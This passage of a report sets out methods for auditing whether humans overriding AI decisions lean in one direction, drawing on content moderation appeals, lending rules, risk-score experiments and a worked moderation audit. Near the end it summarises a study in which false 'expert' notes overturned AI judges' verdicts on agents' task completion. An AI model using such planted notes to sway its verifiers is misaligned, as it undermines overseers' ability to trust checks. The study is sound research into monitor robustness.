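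Between April 2025 and March 2026, the Centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible. It reviewed the content in nearly 3,000 cases and ruled against the platform in 59% of them. It overturned 52% of the removals it reviewed and 63% of the decisions to leave content up. (It also overturned 35% of the account suspensions it could review, but there were fewer than 150 of those.)

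| Policy | Removals overturned | Decisions to leave content up overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 35 of 77 (45%) | 1,006 of 1,433 (70%) |
| Violence and crime | 12 of 20 (60%) | 138 of 183 (75%) |
| Adult nudity | 111 of 229 (48%) | 11 of 18 (61%) |
| Harassment and bullying | 17 of 40 (43%) | 29 of 79 (37%) |
| Restricted goods and services | 65 of 100 (65%) | 0 of 19 (0%) |

The gap between the two rates is wider for hate speech than it is overall, and it is reversed for restricted goods. Hate speech made up about two-thirds of the reviewed decisions to leave content up but only 13% of the reviewed removals. If hate speech is excluded, the Centre overturned 52% of removals and 48% of decisions to leave content up, and platforms no longer look more prone to wrongly leaving content up than to wrongly removing it.

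Campaign groups chose many of the hate speech cases. The Centre reviewed more than 1,000 disputes from three organisations about content that platforms had left up, and it ruled against the platform in 68% of them. The rate was 84% for digiQ, a Slovak group, and 64% for the Polish "NEVER AGAIN" Association. Another group submitted hundreds of disputes about racist comments on Instagram after a single football match, and the Centre had ruled against Meta in all 20 it had reviewed. A few organisations can therefore shift the annual rate by submitting more cases or choosing stronger ones.

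The 70% for hate speech is very weak evidence of how often platforms wrongly leave posts up. With one in every 1,000 posts left online breaking the hate speech rules, the formula above would give 70% if people were about 2,300 times as likely to dispute a violating post as a harmless one. That is quite possible, because people rarely dispute harmless posts. If only one post in 10,000 broke the rules, a ratio of about 23,000 would give the same 70%.

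These rates also don't measure how well people correct AI. The first decision may have been human or automated, and a person may have reviewed it before the dispute reached the Centre. Most of digiQ's cases involved posts in Slovak that automated filters had missed or that the platforms had not assessed at all, and where a post had not been assessed, there was no AI output to override.

Platforms often don't change their decision on a post after a ruling against them. The Centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on the three groups' cases and knew of only a handful that had been carried out. The platforms rejected the others or did not reply. An auditor should therefore record the ruling and what happened to the post separately. The rejections may also reflect real disagreement about the rules, like the disagreement among experts who grade clinical alerts.

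### Default rulings

The percentages above leave out 7,378 cases, or 72% of the Centre's decisions, in which the platform did not provide the content. If the platform hasn't provided it after 30 days, the Centre can rule in the user's favour by default. These rulings don't show that the platform's decision was wrong, because nobody at the Centre examined the content.

Most default rulings concerned suspended accounts. Default rulings also decided about two-thirds of disputes over removed content but only about a third of disputes over content left up, probably partly because the Centre can use the complainant's link to view a post that is still online.

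Some platforms told the Centre that they hadn't sent content because they couldn't find it. In *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* (2025), a YouTube spokesperson blamed a lack of privacy safeguards at the Centre. YouTube and the Centre have since signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube has begun to send content.

Counting default rulings as reversals would raise the share of decisions against platforms from 59% to 88%. Maynard reports a similar share, 85.5%, for the 7,770 outside rulings in the second half of 2025. Maynard suggests that stronger cases may reach the outside bodies, or that platforms may judge their own decisions too leniently in internal reviews. But the total does not separate default rulings from reviewed cases, so missing content may explain much of the high share.

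An auditor should treat the correct outcome of each case decided by default as unknown. If the platforms were right in every such removal case, the true overturn rate for removals would be about 17%. If they were wrong in every one, it would be about 84%. For content left up, the same assumptions give 41% and 75%. The two ranges overlap, so even among the disputes that the Centre decided, the data don't show whether platforms were wrong more often when they removed content or when they left it up.

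### YouTube's switch to automated removal in 2020

The pandemic created a natural experiment at YouTube in March 2020 by sending many of its human reviewers home. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company could either limit removals to what the remaining reviewers could check, which would leave more violating videos up, or let automated systems remove more videos without human review, which would take down more harmless ones. YouTube chose the second option.

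Tubefilter (2020) reports the number of removals before and after the change, and The Verge Today reports the number of appeals. The figures for reinstated videos come from The Verge Today and the Hungarian government's *YouTube set a record in the second quarter of 2020* (2020).

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
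| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 160,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Reinstatements as a share of appeals | 25% | 49% |

The number of reinstatements almost quadrupled, probably because YouTube's appeal reviewers received many more wrongly removed videos, as YouTube had predicted. Someone who saw only the appeals log might conclude instead that the reviewers had become more permissive. Uploaders appealed almost the same share of removals in both periods, so a greater willingness to complain does not explain the rise.

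The episode is an imperfect comparison of human and automated decisions because YouTube also changed how cautious its systems were. It accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, and removals in those areas more than tripled. It also stopped issuing strikes (formal penalties against a channel) for most videos removed without human review. Uploaders then had less to lose from a wrong removal, so some may not have appealed. YouTube also assigned extra staff to appeals, and the new reviewers may have judged cases differently.

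Even after the change, nobody appealed 97% of the removals. If all of those unappealed removals were correct, YouTube wrongly removed about 160,000 videos in the second quarter. If they were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the total was about 5.6 million, and the appeals log can't narrow that range.

Appeal records also can't show the harm that would have resulted if YouTube had limited its removals. It would have left more violating videos online and probably received fewer appeals. An auditor who judged the company only by reinstatements would have preferred that option, however many harmful videos stayed up.

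### Reviews before an appeal

Moderators also override AI systems before any author complains. YouTube says that each quarter its reviewers clear millions of videos that automated systems flagged first. That is far more than the 41,000 videos it reinstated on appeal in early 2020, so the appeals log contains only a small fraction of the permissive overrides. YouTube does not say how many flagged videos the reviewers examined, so an auditor can't calculate an override rate. Like the appeals log, this record shows only permissive overrides.

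Google reports that human review overturned 0.17% of fully automated enforcement decisions on advertisements in the first half of 2025. That seems to be a share of all such decisions, including those that no person reviewed, so the rate among reviewed decisions may be much higher.

### What a random sample would add

Complainants don't choose the cases in a random sample. For Google Maps, human evaluators checked a random sample of all user contributions, such as reviews and photos, and judged 88% of the automated decisions correct (margin of error 81% to 92%). That implies an error rate of about 12%, whereas successful appeals at Google Shopping overturned fewer than 0.05% of decisions. The two services differ, so the method doesn't explain the whole gap, but appeals could easily miss most errors.

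The Maps figure still doesn't show the direction of the errors, because it combines content wrongly removed with content wrongly left up. YouTube measures one direction by drawing a random sample of views and asking reviewers whether the videos broke its rules. According to Google, 0.14% to 0.15% of views in the second quarter of 2025 were of violating videos. This captures violations that YouTube missed, weighted by views, but not wrong removals, since nobody can watch a video that YouTube has taken down.

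To measure errors in both directions, a platform would need one sample of unappealed removals and another of unappealed posts left up. Suppose YouTube had sampled 1,000 unappealed removals from the second quarter of 2020 and found that 100 were wrong. It could then have estimated that 10% of all unappealed removals that quarter were wrong, give or take 2 percentage points. That is about 1.1 million videos, with a range of 0.9 million to 1.3 million, which is much narrower than 160,000 to 5.6 million.

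The sample of posts left up would need a different design. If one post in 1,000 breaks the rules, a sample of 1,000 will contain about one violation, too few for a useful estimate. The platform could draw more heavily from posts that users reported or that the classifier scored as borderline, then weight the results to represent all posts. It would still need to include some posts that nobody reported and the classifier rated as safe, because complaints and scores would miss the violations among them.

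## Experiments that vary what the AI says

A random sample shows how many errors an AI and its reviewers left behind, but errors in one direction may be easier to spot than errors in the other. Researchers who write the AI's outputs themselves can make errors in the two directions equally large and equally common. If reviewers then correct one kind more often, the researchers have measured directional bias directly, without waiting for outcomes, which a decision might change or hide.

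### Measuring a lean with seeded errors

A seeded error is a deliberately wrong output that an auditor places in the review queue. In an invented test, an auditor takes 200 cases whose correct risk scores are near the middle of a 20-point scale. The auditor picks half of them at random and shows reviewers a score three points too high, and shows a score three points too low for the rest. The measure is:

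*Lean on seeded errors = correction rate for outputs set too high − correction rate for outputs set too low*

If reviewers correct 40 of the 100 high scores and 65 of the 100 low ones, the result is 40% − 65%, or −25 percentage points. A negative result means they raise scores more readily than they lower them. Correcting every error would have moved 100 scores down and 100 up, for a net movement of zero, so the reviewers' net 25 upward corrections are all directional bias. With 100 errors in each direction, the margin of error is about 13 points either way, so the auditor could be fairly confident of the bias's direction but not of its size.

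The random split makes the two groups of cases alike in everything except the error. The software fault in Allegheny County also made some scores too high and others too low, but the calls scored too low seem to have been riskier to begin with.

The test also needs some correct scores. Reviewers who added three points to every score would fix all the low ones without noticing any errors, and only their changes to the correct scores would show that they were not detecting errors.

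Even a well-designed test doesn't show why reviewers override the AI more in one direction. Reviewers might catch low scores more often because they fear missing a dangerous case, or because case files contain more evidence of danger than of safety.

The results may also not carry over to daily work. Participants in an online experiment don't decide whether a real person goes to jail, and reviewers who know they are being tested may check more carefully than usual. The planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the AI's own.

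### People checking figures from company reports

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each participant saw ten tables, each with a suggested figure, and marked each suggestion as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the suggestions by hand, modelling the wrong ones on mistakes language models had made in the same task.

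In their experiment, Beck and colleagues distinguish between overcorrection (rejecting a correct figure) and undercorrection (accepting a wrong one), but they pool figures that were too high with figures that were too low. A participant who caught only overstated emissions could therefore get the same results as one who caught only understated emissions.

A fair test needs the same kinds of error in both directions, because some kinds were much harder to catch than others. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. If the swapped digits had made figures too low and the rule errors had made them too high, separating the directions afterwards and applying the formula above would give −51 points even for participants with no lean.

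People can also misjudge correct outputs. The suggested figure for one company, BlackBerry, was right, but recognising that took specialist knowledge, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly. In an ordinary override log, the suggestion would look like an obvious AI mistake.

The researchers also tested whether extra work discourages overrides. Half of the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to reject it. Those with the extra step rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and correct. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, but this difference disappeared in a regression that controlled for participants' characteristics. The drop in rejections supports the earlier argument that requiring a form for only one kind of override can bias overrides in one direction.

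People with more negative attitudes to AI caught more errors and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct figures. Their advantage in accuracy depends on how common errors are. Four of the seven tables that counted towards the results contained an error, far more than most organisations would tolerate. In a hypothetical example, a sceptical reviewer catches 70% of errors and rejects 20% of correct outputs, while a trusting reviewer catches 60% and rejects 10%. When four outputs in seven are wrong, the sceptical reviewer is right 74% of the time and the trusting reviewer 73%. When one in 20 is wrong, the sceptical reviewer is right 80% of the time and the trusting reviewer 89%. An auditor who seeds too many errors could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about which reviewers are more accurate.

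Two other results bear on whether tests like this are realistic. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% of participants made no clear difference, but so small a prize is weak evidence of how reviewers behave when they could lose their job over a mistake. Participants who saw three wrong suggestions at the start also did no better or worse on the remaining tables than those who saw three correct ones. This is mildly reassuring for auditors who worry that seeded errors will change how people review, though the test was only ten tables long.

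### Laypeople predicting rearrest

In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) recruited 531 people online to predict whether people sentenced in Pennsylvania had been rearrested within three years. For 25 cases, participants also saw a statistical model's estimate of the probability of rearrest. About half saw it immediately, and the others answered first and could then revise. The researchers varied when participants saw the estimate but did not alter the estimate itself, so any errors in it were the model's own.

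The true outcomes were known, and participants could disagree with the model in either direction. Counting any probability above 50% as a prediction of rearrest, the model predicted rearrest for 29.5% of people. Participants who could see its estimates predicted it for 58.2%, and the actual rate was 42%. Participants and model disagreed in 34.6% of cases. Together, these figures imply the following split:

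| Model's prediction | Share of all cases | Participants disagreed (share of all cases) | Directional override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rearrest | 70.5% | about 32% | about 45% |
| Rearrest | 29.5% | about 3% | about 10% |

Participants moved a net 28.7% of cases towards rearrest, and the correct net movement was 12.5%, so they had a directional bias of about 16 percentage points towards rearrest. Participants saw only the model's probability, not a yes-or-no prediction, so these were not quite overrides. Someone who saw an estimate of 45% and answered "rearrest" may not have felt they were contradicting the model.

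Participants gave both a probability and a yes-or-no answer, so the experiment can also separate two causes of the bias, skewed risk estimates and a skewed threshold for predicting rearrest, which field records usually mix together. The researchers paid participants for accuracy and treated both kinds of error equally, so the best threshold was 50%. Only about a third of participants consistently used it. When participants put the risk below 50%, they still predicted rearrest 26% of the time.

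Excluding estimates of exactly 50%, the published error rates imply that participants predicted rearrest in about 57% of cases. If they had applied a 50% threshold to their own estimates, they would have predicted it in about 49%. The true rate was 42%, so a little over half of the excess came from using too low a threshold, and the rest from overestimating the risk. Unequal payments can't explain the low threshold, although some participants may have felt that missing a future offender was the worse error, regardless of payment.

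After seeing the model's estimate, participants in Fogliato and colleagues' study moved their probabilities an average of 37% of the way towards it, a figure that pools upward and downward moves. They changed only 10.2% of their yes-or-no answers, and slightly more than half of those changes were from rearrest to no rearrest. This small majority doesn't show a bias towards leniency, because participants had initially predicted rearrest more often than no rearrest and so had more of those answers to change.

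Some of the changes increased disagreement with the model. Agreement rose from 61.7% to 65.4% of answers, a gain of 3.7 points. Since participants changed 10.2% of answers, about 7% of all answers must have moved into agreement with the model and about 3% out of it. An auditor who counted every change as deference to the model would misclassify almost a third of them.

Fogliato and colleagues did check one effect by direction. Experiments by Green and Chen had found that showing a risk score increased the predicted risk more for Black defendants than for white ones. Fogliato and colleagues found no such difference in cases where the model's estimate was higher than the participant's own.

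It is doubtful how far these findings apply to courts. Participants typically spent about 10 seconds on each case, and judges consider more than risk. In the Pennsylvania records, judges jailed 68% of people convicted of drug felonies and 21% of those convicted of drug misdemeanours, although the rearrest rates were nearly the same (47% and 45%). A directional bias in predictions may therefore not lead to the same bias in sentences.

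### Professionals and crowdworkers

*A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) examined whether professionals behave differently. In similar tasks, 393 crowdworkers, 25 data scientists and 29 people with a background in criminology or prison work estimated the risk that someone leaving prison would commit another violent crime. Most then saw a machine-learning estimate and could revise their own.

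The group with prison or criminology expertise revised 37% of their estimates, compared with about 26% for crowdworkers and 13% for data scientists. Revisions generally moved towards the algorithm, but Portela and colleagues pool increases and decreases, so their results don't show whether the experts were equally willing to move both ways or accepted higher estimates and resisted lower ones. The study's main measure of accuracy, the AUC, doesn't show this either, because it reflects only how well people rank cases.

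Interviews after the experiment suggest that the groups' directional biases might differ. People with prison or criminology expertise counted a reoffending risk above 30% as high, while some data scientists did not count even 50% as high. A test on crowdworkers or engineers could therefore miss a bias among the staff who use the tool at work.

Some professionals also said that, when filling in the real tool, they sometimes offset a high rating on one item with a lower one on another so that the final score matched their own view. The Virginia pretrial officer who changed answers to see whether the recommendation moved did something similar. An auditor could not detect this habit by seeding an error in the final score, because the reviewer changes the inputs before the score appears. The auditor would need a second person to fill in the items for the same case.

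Asking reviewers for their own answer before they see the AI's makes it easy to record the direction of each change, but it may affect the answers. In one part of this study, crowdworkers who knew they would see the algorithm's estimate gave less accurate first answers than those who never saw it (an AUC of 0.58 against 0.65). The researchers suggest that the first group tried less hard because they expected a chance to revise. The difference was only weakly significant, and the comparison group had 17 people. In the Pennsylvania experiment, final accuracy was almost the same whether or not participants answered first.

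### Random scores in college admissions

Deliberately adding errors to AI outputs used in real decisions can harm people. A university, for example, could not fairly give an applicant a score it knew was too low. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem in a field experiment at a selective US university, covering 19,545 applications in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. They trained two similarly accurate machine-learning models on slightly different past data, and each model scored every applicant from 1 to 10. Admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random, and nobody knew which was better. The models disagreed about 73% of applicants, and their scores differed by an average of 1.5 points across the whole pool.

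Among applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing officers the higher score instead of the lower one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The data are consistent with anything from a small decrease to an increase of about one point. Only about 4% of these applicants were admitted when officers saw the lower score, so one more point would raise their chances by about a quarter, which is enough to matter to them.

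This design pools the two directions. The estimate compares a higher score with a lower one, so it adds the boost from a high score to the penalty from a low one. A true effect of 0.4 points could be a 0.2-point boost plus a 0.2-point penalty, or a 0.4-point boost with no penalty. To separate the boost from the penalty, the university would have had to show some officers no score, or a score midway between the two.

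Even then, the experiment could not have measured bias, because there was no agreed correct answer. The officers also weren't overriding anything in the usual sense, since the score was a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, not a recommendation to admit or reject.

The study also shows how easily an auditor could find a lean that isn't there. When the second model's score was four points higher than the first's, showing the higher score appeared to raise admissions by 3.7 percentage points. When it was five points higher, showing it appeared to reduce admissions by 4.7 percentage points. Each result was statistically significant, but the two make no sense together as a response to the score. Lee and colleagues tested a dozen such subgroups, and a few striking results are likely to occur by chance.

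The same design would be more informative where the correct answer eventually becomes known. A lender could randomise which of two credit models' scores its staff see and later compare both scores with repayment. For each approved loan, the lender could then tell whether the displayed score had been too optimistic or too pessimistic, but it would not know whether the rejected applicants would have repaid.

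### Giving judges a score at random

Other experiments vary whether decision makers see a score at all. Lee and colleagues summarise a trial in which Imai and colleagues randomised whether judges received the Public Safety Assessment, a points-based bail tool. Giving judges the assessment had little overall effect on their decisions or on the arrested people's later behaviour.

"Little overall effect" again combines changes in both directions, which can cancel out. Suppose that seeing the scores leads judges to detain 40 more high-risk people and release 40 more low-risk ones. The total number detained stays the same, although the scores have changed 80 decisions. Equal numbers in both directions would suggest that judges respond evenly to high and low scores, while 40 extra detentions and no extra releases would suggest that they respond mainly to high scores. Results for each score level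 would show which happened, but Lee and colleagues' summary gives only the overall result.

### When reviewers miss the worst outputs

According to Lee and colleagues, Sele and Chugunova (2024) found in an experiment on human monitoring that people were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. People reading an override log tend to assume the opposite, that reviewers catch the worst errors and let small ones pass. Lee and colleagues don't say in their summary whether the least accurate recommendations were too high or too low, so the finding is evidence about reviewers' skill but not about directional bias.

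If this happens at work, though, the direction of the overrides in a log can be badly misleading. In an invented example, an AI sets 100 forecasts 20 units too high and another 100 forecasts five units too low. Reviewers fully correct 20% of the large errors and 60% of the small ones. The log shows 20 cuts and 60 raises, which makes it look as if the AI's forecasts were mostly too low. Correcting every error would have lowered the forecasts by a net 1,500 units, but the reviewers lowered them by only 100, so their directional bias is 1,400 units upward.

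An auditor who inferred the AI's errors from the overrides would adjust the system upward and make it worse. A low override rate for one type of output is therefore a reason to check a sample of that type, since the rate can be low even when the AI handles it badly. Seeded errors should also come in several sizes, with the same sizes in both directions, so that a failure to catch large errors isn't mistaken for directional bias.

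### Grades, drafted notes and agent actions

Many people now review the work of language models and of AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. Of the experiments with people described above, *Bias in the Loop* is the closest to this kind of review, because the errors it used imitated those of language models. None of those experiments tested teachers changing an AI's grades, clinicians editing AI-drafted notes, or developers approving a coding agent's actions.

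Only some override records can reveal directional bias. A grading log can, because teachers can either raise or lower the AI's suggested grade. An experiment could show different teachers the same essay, with a suggested grade that is five points too high for some and five points too low for others. Teachers might be more reluctant to lower a grade than to raise one, since students rarely complain about a mark that is too generous.

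Edits to a clinical note have no direction until the auditor defines one. The two directions could be adding and deleting symptoms, or making a diagnosis sound more or less certain. To test the first pair, a seeded test could insert an invented symptom into some drafts and leave a real one out of others. Clinicians would probably find the invented symptom easier to spot because it is on the page, so they might correct it more often even if they don't lean towards deleting symptoms.

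An approval log for a coding agent usually covers only actions the agent proposed, such as deleting a file, which the developer then allowed or rejected. A developer who approves 97% of them may be clicking "yes" without reading, or may be carefully reviewing an agent that is nearly always right. Deliberately including harmful actions among the proposals would show which, but not whether the developer is equally good at spotting needless caution. To test that, the agent must also sometimes hold back a harmless action and ask whether to go ahead. The test could run on a copy of the system, so that approving a harmful action does no damage.

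*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) describes a more symmetric test, though on AI reviewers rather than people. Four language models, with tools to check the work, judged whether other AI agents had completed their tasks. Brown and colleagues then repeated each judgment with a false note saying that an expert had already found the work either incomplete or complete, and measured how often each kind of note overturned verdicts that had been correct without it. Correct verdicts of "complete" were overturned more often than correct verdicts of "incomplete" on database tasks (61% against 34%), file tasks (50% against 18%), web research (53% against 14%) and command-line tasks (28% against 5%). The pattern reversed on a set of software repairs (21% against 36%), and with all five datasets pooled, only two of the four models were clearly easier to push towards "incomplete".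 A test on people should likewise give each direction its own denominator and include a comparison without the note. The two notes were not perfectly matched, however, because one said that the agent had left "some" requirements unmet and the other that it had met "all" of them, and a single doubtful detail is enough to make the first seem true.

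## An audit step by step, with a worked example

An organisation can run most of these tests on its own reviewers, but only if its log holds enough detail. Many logs don't, sometimes because the software saves the reviewer's decision over the AI's original output. For every case that reached a reviewer, an audit needs these fields:

| Field | Use in an audit |
|---|---|
| AI output and score, saved before review | Gives the direction of each change and identifies cases that looked alike to the AI |
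| Model version and cut-off | A new version can change the direction of overrides while reviewers behave as before |
| Reviewer | Separates one person's habits from a lean that the whole team shares |
| Final decision, with any later reversal | A doctor may cancel an order after an alert and place it again the next day |
| Reason | Separates overrides that follow a policy from the reviewer's own judgment |
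| Time spent | Identifies decisions made too quickly for anyone to have read the case |
| What the reviewer saw | Shows whether the reviewer had information that the AI lacked |
| How the case reached review | A complaint, a low-confidence flag and a random draw each bring in different cases |
| Later outcome | Supplies the correct answer, where the decision neither changes nor hides it |

The log needs the same fields for cases that reviewers left unchanged. If reviewers can edit the AI's inputs, as the pretrial officers in Virginia could, the log should also keep the original inputs.

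### How US banks track overrides

US bank examiners have had lenders track the direction of overrides for decades. Detailed guidance came from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) recommended two measures for checking a scoring system:

*High-side override rate = applicants declined with scores above the cut-off ÷ all applicants above the cut-off*

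*Low-side override rate = applicants approved with scores below the cut-off ÷ all applicants below the cut-off*

These are directional override rates.

The OCC also sorted overrides by reason. Policy overrides follow a special rule for certain applications, informational overrides use facts that the score leaves out (such as large deposits at the bank), and intuitive overrides rest on "gut feeling". The OCC told banks to track each group separately, check how the resulting loans performed, and phase out overrides that they could not show to be effective. The FDIC tells examiners to review the number and types of overrides, check that management tracks their performance, and assess their effect on the quality of the bank's loans.

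One OCC warning concerned borderline applicants. Some banks sent everyone who scored between, say, 190 and 210 to an analyst, and counted as overrides only the approvals below 190 and the declines above 210. Their override rates left out the cases that depended most on human judgment. The OCC told banks to use the upper score, 210, as the cut-off. This includes the borderline cases but affects the apparent direction of overrides. If analysts approve 500 borderline applicants and decline another 500, the bank will record 500 lenient overrides and no harsh ones. An auditor studying direction should report the borderline band separately.

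Lending records also show repayment outcomes only for applicants the bank approved. The OCC notes that a bank may need 18 to 24 months to learn whether people approved through low-side overrides repay. Banks also lack outcomes for declined applicants when they build scoring models, and they fill the gap with assumptions about how those applicants would have behaved, a practice the FDIC calls reject inferencing. If an audit of high-side overrides relies on such assumptions, its reliability depends on theirs.

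Examiners also used overrides to look for discrimination. They might compare applicants approved through an override with applicants from a legally protected group who had similar scores but were declined by the bank. An overall override rate can hide this problem if overrides favor one group and disfavor another, and the two effects cancel out.

In April 2026, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded the 1997 guidance. The OCC issued the replacement jointly with the FDIC and the Federal Reserve. It is not enforceable and does not cover generative AI or AI agents. The two override rates are still in the OCC's *Retail Lending* (2021), a handbook for examiners that is not on the 2026 list of rescinded documents.

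### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after it reaches the market and monitor its operation in use. None of these purposes refers explicitly to the direction of overrides. According to the European Commission, Article 14 requires that overseers be able to interpret the system's output correctly, override it and interrupt the system.

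Neither article applies yet. Most of the Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Technical standards are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published by then.

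A company's log could record a lot about the software and little about the people who review its outputs. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs, timestamps and error messages is not enough for high-risk work that people and AI share, because many failures come from breakdowns in delegation and oversight. A record-keeping guide from the appliedAI Institute recommends also logging the changes that users make. An auditor could work out the direction of overrides from those changes if the log also keeps the original outputs.

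### Step 1: fix the direction and the intended cost ratio

This full audit uses the moderation example from the start of this report. An AI scores 10,000 posts for harm, allows 9,000 and blocks 1,000. Reviewers examine every post and change 270 from allow to block and 150 from block to allow.

Before opening the log, the auditor writes down which direction counts as positive (here, towards blocking) and asks the platform how bad a wrongly allowed post is compared with a wrongly blocked one. Suppose the platform answers that the two are equally bad. Reviewers should then block a post when it is more likely than not to be harmful. If a wrongly allowed post were four times as bad, they should block when the probability of harm exceeds 20%.

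Managers should choose the ratio before seeing the results, because almost any lean can look reasonable if they choose it afterward. A platform may also need several ratios, since wrongly allowing a threat of violence is probably worse than wrongly allowing spam. At the same time, the auditor should set the period and model versions the audit will cover, and the smallest bias that would matter.

### Step 2: calculate the directional rates

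The directional override rates are 3% towards blocking and 15% towards allowing. An auditor should repeat the calculation for each band of AI scores, each model version and each way posts reached review.

Suppose that 7,000 of the allowed posts had very low harm scores and 2,000 had scores close to the cut-off. If reviewers blocked 40 of the first group (0.6%) and 230 of the second (11.5%), that would suggest they wanted a lower cut-off than the AI's. If they had blocked 3% of each group, they would have been using information unrelated to the score, or making slips.

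### Step 3: compare reviewers on similar cases

Raw rates for individual reviewers can mislead because reviewers see different posts. Suppose two people each block 10% of the borderline posts that the AI allowed and 1% of the safe ones. If 80% of the first person's posts are borderline and 20% of the second's are, their overall rates will be 8.2% and 2.8%. The first looks about three times as strict, although both block each kind of post at the same rate.

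A multilevel logistic model adjusts for such differences. For posts that the AI allowed, it takes this form:

*Log-odds of changing "allow" to "block" = a + b × AI score + c × type of post + reviewer effect*

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of an override. The reviewer effect is what remains after the model accounts for the score and post type. It is positive for someone who blocks more of these posts than an average colleague would. A second equation models changes from block to allow in the same way.

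The two effects should be read together. A reviewer with a positive effect in both equations intervenes more in both directions than colleagues do. A reviewer with a positive effect for blocking and a negative effect for allowing leans more towards blocking than colleagues do.

The model is called multilevel because it groups posts by reviewer and assumes that reviewer effects follow a common bell curve. This pulls each reviewer's estimated rate toward the average, especially when the reviewer has handled few posts. Suppose the average reviewer blocks 3% of the posts the AI allowed. One reviewer has blocked 4 out of 50 and another 160 out of 2,000, so both have a raw rate of 8%. If reviewer effects typically vary by about 0.5 on the log-odds scale, the model would estimate about 4.5% for the first reviewer and 7.8% for the second.

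A reviewer who receives more harmful posts for reasons that the score misses will still look strict. Assigning even part of the queue at random solves that problem. The model also compares reviewers only with one another, so if the whole team blocks too much, everyone's effect could be close to zero. Detecting a shared bias requires knowing the correct answers.

### Step 4: find out which decisions were right

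A moderated post, unlike a sales forecast, has no later outcome to check against, so the platform needs a blind re-review. (Seeded errors can supplement it by showing which mistakes reviewers catch, but they don't reveal how often the AI makes each kind.)

Re-reviewers should see the post, the thread around it and anything else the first reviewer saw. They should not see the AI's score, either decision or a label such as "restored on appeal". The auditor should shuffle changed and unchanged posts together, because re-reviewers who received only disputed posts would infer that something was wrong with the first decision.

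Small error rates in the re-review can cause large errors in the audit. Reviewers left 8,730 posts allowed. If 60 of those are harmful and re-reviewers wrongly condemn 1% of the other 8,670, they will report about 87 false errors on top of the real ones. A second person who doesn't know the first person's verdicts should therefore judge every post the first condemned, mixed with some the first cleared. Checking only the condemned posts would remove false alarms but leave harmful posts that the first person missed.

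The re-reviewers may also share the original reviewers' habits, especially if they come from the same team. Using people from another office, or having the people who wrote the policy settle disagreements, reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

### Step 5: calculate the directional bias

Suppose that the platform can afford to re-review all 10,000 posts and finds the following:

| AI's output and reviewer's decision | Posts | Final decision wrong | What the error means |
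|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed, kept allowed | 8,730 | 60 | A harmful post stayed up |
| Allowed, changed to block | 270 | 150 | The reviewer took down a harmless post |
| Blocked, kept blocked | 850 | 120 | A harmless post stayed down |
| Blocked, changed to allow | 150 | 20 | The reviewer restored a harmful post |

The AI had wrongly allowed 180 posts: the 60 that reviewers missed and the 120 that they correctly blocked (270 − 150). It had wrongly blocked 250: the 120 that reviewers missed and the 130 that they correctly restored (150 − 20). Correcting every error would therefore have changed the number of blocks by 180 − 250, or 70 fewer. The reviewers made a net 120 more:

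*Directional bias = 120 − (180 − 250) = 190 posts towards blocking*

Counting the errors in the final decisions is a quicker way to get the same answer. After review, 270 harmless posts were blocked and 80 harmful ones were allowed, a difference of 190.

25% of the AI's blocks were wrong, compared with only 2% of its decisions to allow a post, so the reviewers restored too few posts and blocked too many. The directional rates had made them look biased in the opposite direction.

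The overrides still reduced the total number of errors from 430 to 350, but they increased the platform's excess blocks from 70 to 190. An audit should report both facts, because a manager who saw only the bias might end a review process that was making decisions more accurate.

Whether the changes towards blocking were worth making depends on the cost ratio. They removed 120 harmful posts and 150 harmless ones, so they pay only if:

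*120 × cost of a wrongly allowed post > 150 × cost of a wrongly blocked post*

The changes towards blocking were worth making only if a wrongly allowed post does more than 1.25 times as much harm as a wrongly blocked one. The platform had set this ratio at 1 to 1, so as a group these changes did slightly more harm than good. At 4 to 1, they would have been well worth making. The changes towards allowing restored 130 harmless posts and 20 harmful ones, so they were worth making at any ratio below 6.5 to 1.

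These are averages, so a group of changes can be worthwhile overall even if some of them should not have been made. If 70 of the 270 blocked posts had only a 10% chance of being harmful, blocking them would have removed about seven harmful posts and 63 harmless ones. Even if leaving up a harmful post is four times as bad as removing a harmless one, the platform would have done better to leave those 70 up. An auditor should therefore repeat the calculation for posts with low scores.

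### Sampling instead of re-reviewing everything

Re-reviewing all 10,000 posts would take about as much work as the original review. A smaller audit could cover all 420 overrides, all 850 kept blocks and a random 600 of the 8,730 kept allows, for a total of 1,870 posts.

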